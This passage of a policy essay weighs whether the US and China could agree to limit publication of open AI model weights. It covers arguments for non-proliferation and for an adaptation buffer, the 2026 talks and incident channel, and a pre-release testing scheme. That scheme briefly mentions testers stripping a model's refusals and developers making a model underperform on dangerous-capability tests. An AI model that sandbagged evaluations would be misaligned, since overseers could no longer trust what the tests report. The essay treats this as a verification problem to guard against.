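Early fears about a model can be wrong. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse, then published it in November after finding no strong evidence that people had misused the smaller versions. Governments that had negotiated a treaty on models of that strength would have spent their effort on something harmless. Later negotiators know more about which abilities matter, but they cannot recall the models already published. News of their talks may also lead companies to publish more models before a deadline, which some already have a reason to do under China's draft export controls.

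### Whether to aim for restraint at all

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argued for stopping the spread of dangerous AI abilities. They compare advanced AI with the materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which rival powers kept from terrorists without trusting one another. Governments can deter one another with threats, but threats do little against a cult that wants mass death, so the remaining option is to deny the cult the means. They want states to track advanced chips, protect the weights of the most capable models from theft, and have developers build in safeguards against misuse.

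The case for restraint in *Superintelligence Strategy* is strongest for biological weapons, where one successful attack could kill a great many people and defences take years to build. It is weaker for hacking, because open models have been matching the most capable models within four to seven months. Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the paper, is now chief AI officer of Meta, which still publishes some of its models.

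Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in the same year that non-proliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse. The first model to reach an ability is very expensive, but others soon match it for far less. To keep the ability scarce, a government would have to control ever more people with ever smaller budgets, which would take very intrusive powers. Toner proposes that society accept the spread and use the time before it happens, which she calls an *adaptation buffer*, to strengthen its defences.

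How much a buffer helps depends on how long defenders need. If they need longer than the lag, they are exposed for the difference. With hypothetical numbers, if hospitals need 8 months to secure their systems and the lag is 5, they are exposed for 3 months, and a deal that lengthens the lag by 3 months eliminates that exposure. If a country needs 60 months to build up vaccine production, the same deal cuts its exposure only from 55 months to 52.

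Toner and the supporters of non-proliferation therefore agree that delay is worthwhile and disagree mainly about how much of it governments can achieve and what they would have to give up for it. Only limits on publication lengthen the buffer, because slowing frontier development doesn't change how long others take to catch up.

Supporters of American exports doubt that restraint is the right aim, because they expect other countries to get AI from someone and want that supplier to be American. In May, Bessent extended the idea to safety rules, saying that Washington would put American "best practices" and "values" into them and "roll those out to the world". In November he called American laboratories' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

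This case holds for rented services but is weak for downloads, because a country that signs up for an American service can still download GLM-5.3.

The Chinese government presents openness as a public good. At the Shanghai conference in July, Xi Jinping described China as the leading advocate of open-source AI, Quartz (2026) reported. The best argument for openness is that countries without their own models should not have to depend on a supplier that can cut them off. Beijing no longer supports openness without exception. Its commerce ministry defended the draft export controls by saying they would "prevent misuse and abuse" and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times.

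Independent advocates support open source for reasons that do not depend on which country prevails. Mozilla organised a joint statement in 2023 arguing that public access and scrutiny make technology safer, and that tight control by a few companies is itself dangerous. Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, argues that the risk lies in "who owns and operates" the server a model runs on rather than in who made the model, Semafor reported. Her argument addresses concerns about data flowing to China, but not misuse, because the person running the server may be the criminal.

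These advocates would have opposed a deal on weights even between friendly governments, partly for a reason that bears on the estimate above. The months counted in p × f × D are months when everyone goes without the model. A ban strict enough to cover GLM-5.2 would have kept it from ransomware gangs, but also from Hugging Face when the company needed a model that would analyse an attack. That trade looks poor for models that mostly write code and much better for one that could guide a trained scientist through making a pathogen.

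### The talks of 2026

Officials and scholars in both countries say they fear advanced AI reaching non-state groups. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had just exposed serious flaws in widely used software, and banks were hurrying to repair their systems. Bessent announced that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* reported that both governments were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs. A text on the website of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, a Beijing research institute, concludes that neither country would benefit if small groups gained biological abilities that only advanced state laboratories once had.

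Both governments say they fear powerful AI models reaching non-state actors, and each would benefit from restrictions meant to prevent that. American restrictions would mostly keep American models under American control, and Beijing cites the same danger to justify controls that also protect its companies' technology. The shared interest is probably real, since criminals attack banks and hospitals in both countries. But a government can sincerely want to keep these models from non-state actors and still prefer limits that hurt the other side more.

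The main agreement came during Xi's visit to Washington in September. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese government's text was nearly identical but used the word AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The dialogue was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

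An incident channel helps when one side needs to explain something quickly. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, imagined AI agents accidentally breaking into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. Neither government now has a clear way to assure the other that such a break-in was not a deliberate attack. The investor Stephen Wu asked what would count as an incident and who would sit at each end of the line. The published texts specify neither, and the channel does not oblige anyone to prevent incidents.

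Within a month the two governments were arguing again. On 19 October the US Department of Homeland Security made public a late-July order for civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, citing the risk that government data could reach China, according to Boston 25 News. China's commerce ministry replied that the order disregarded the leaders' understandings, and urged Washington to make full use of the AI dialogue. If officials use the dialogue to complain about bans on each other's companies, they will have less time to discuss criminals and terrorists.

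Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should strengthen coordination against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account mentions an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but not the incident channel or any limit on releasing models. The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks contains that agreement. The agreement concerns the two countries' own armed forces rather than third parties.

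*As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) quotes analysts who saw little substance in the meeting between the two leaders. The American rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies took effect the day they met. They are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that Chinese officials worry the United States regulates its most advanced models too lightly. He also said both sides want to be able to manage a cross-border crisis. Chan thought an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Brookings lists the approach to open-source models among the issues the US–China dialogue has not settled.

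All this suggests that the two powers are fairly likely to talk and share warnings, but much less likely to stop publishing strong models. In Shenzhen, Trump called superintelligence "almost completely good", and he has said that the United States opposes anything that would "control or stifle" it.

### What an agreement on published weights would have to verify

The two governments would first have to agree which models the limit covers. China's draft controls use training compute, size and ranking. Size is the easiest to check, because anyone can count the parameters in a model file, but it is a poor guide to danger. Kimi K3 exceeds the draft's size limit, yet it wrote no full exploits in the joint British and American test. The Straits Times reported that Alibaba plans models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, so a size limit would soon cover many models regardless of their abilities. Better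 methods will also let smaller models do what only large ones can do now.

Testing for dangerous abilities measures the right thing but requires far more trust. That joint test took place before Moonshot published K3, so testing a Chinese model before release is possible. A US–China agreement would need tests that both sides accept, and the work would run roughly as follows:

1. The developer gives testers from both countries the finished model.
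2. The testers measure what it can do as it stands, and again after retraining it to drop its refusals and perform as well as possible, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.
3. They record a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single weight.
4. After publication, anyone can check that the public file has the same fingerprint.

The second step guards against a developer training its model to do badly on the test, and the last two guard against it submitting a weaker version than the one it publishes. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, which would be a start on the first two steps. But joint testing would show each side what the other can do, and detailed tests of hacking or biological skill are dangerous to share.

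Researchers would notice a forbidden model within hours of its publication, but by then people would have copied it. Checks would therefore have to come before release, and each government would need to know what its companies are about to publish. Beijing has begun to collect that information through its interim export register. No earlier revision of the catalogue came with such a register, and ChinaTalk interprets it as a way to gather data before deciding what to license. Washington has dropped its own control on weights. To satisfy each other, the two governments would have to exchange lists of planned releases, and companies would object to showing their product plans to a rival's government.

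A ban on publishing model weights would also not stop a government from privately giving a copy to a friendly state. China has promised WAICO members extra help with AI exports, and the United States has its own partners to reward. K3's weights fit on a single portable drive, so inspectors could not find every such copy.

Theft raises a similar difficulty. If a strong American model appeared on a file-sharing site, Beijing could not easily tell whether thieves had stolen it or its developer had deliberately released it, and Washington would have the same doubt about a Chinese model. Rules on how companies guard their weights would reduce the doubt, but checking compliance would require each side to let the other's inspectors near its most valuable files. The incident channel could help if it covered stolen models, because defenders would at least get prompt warning of what they might face.

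The agreement would also have to cover developers outside both countries. Mistral, like nearly every AI developer outside China, trains its models on American-designed chips, so Washington could require chip buyers to accept the same limits. European governments that took the June shutdown as a reason to build their own models would probably resent that requirement, and France would have to decide whether to restrain Mistral, one of the few European companies that can build them.
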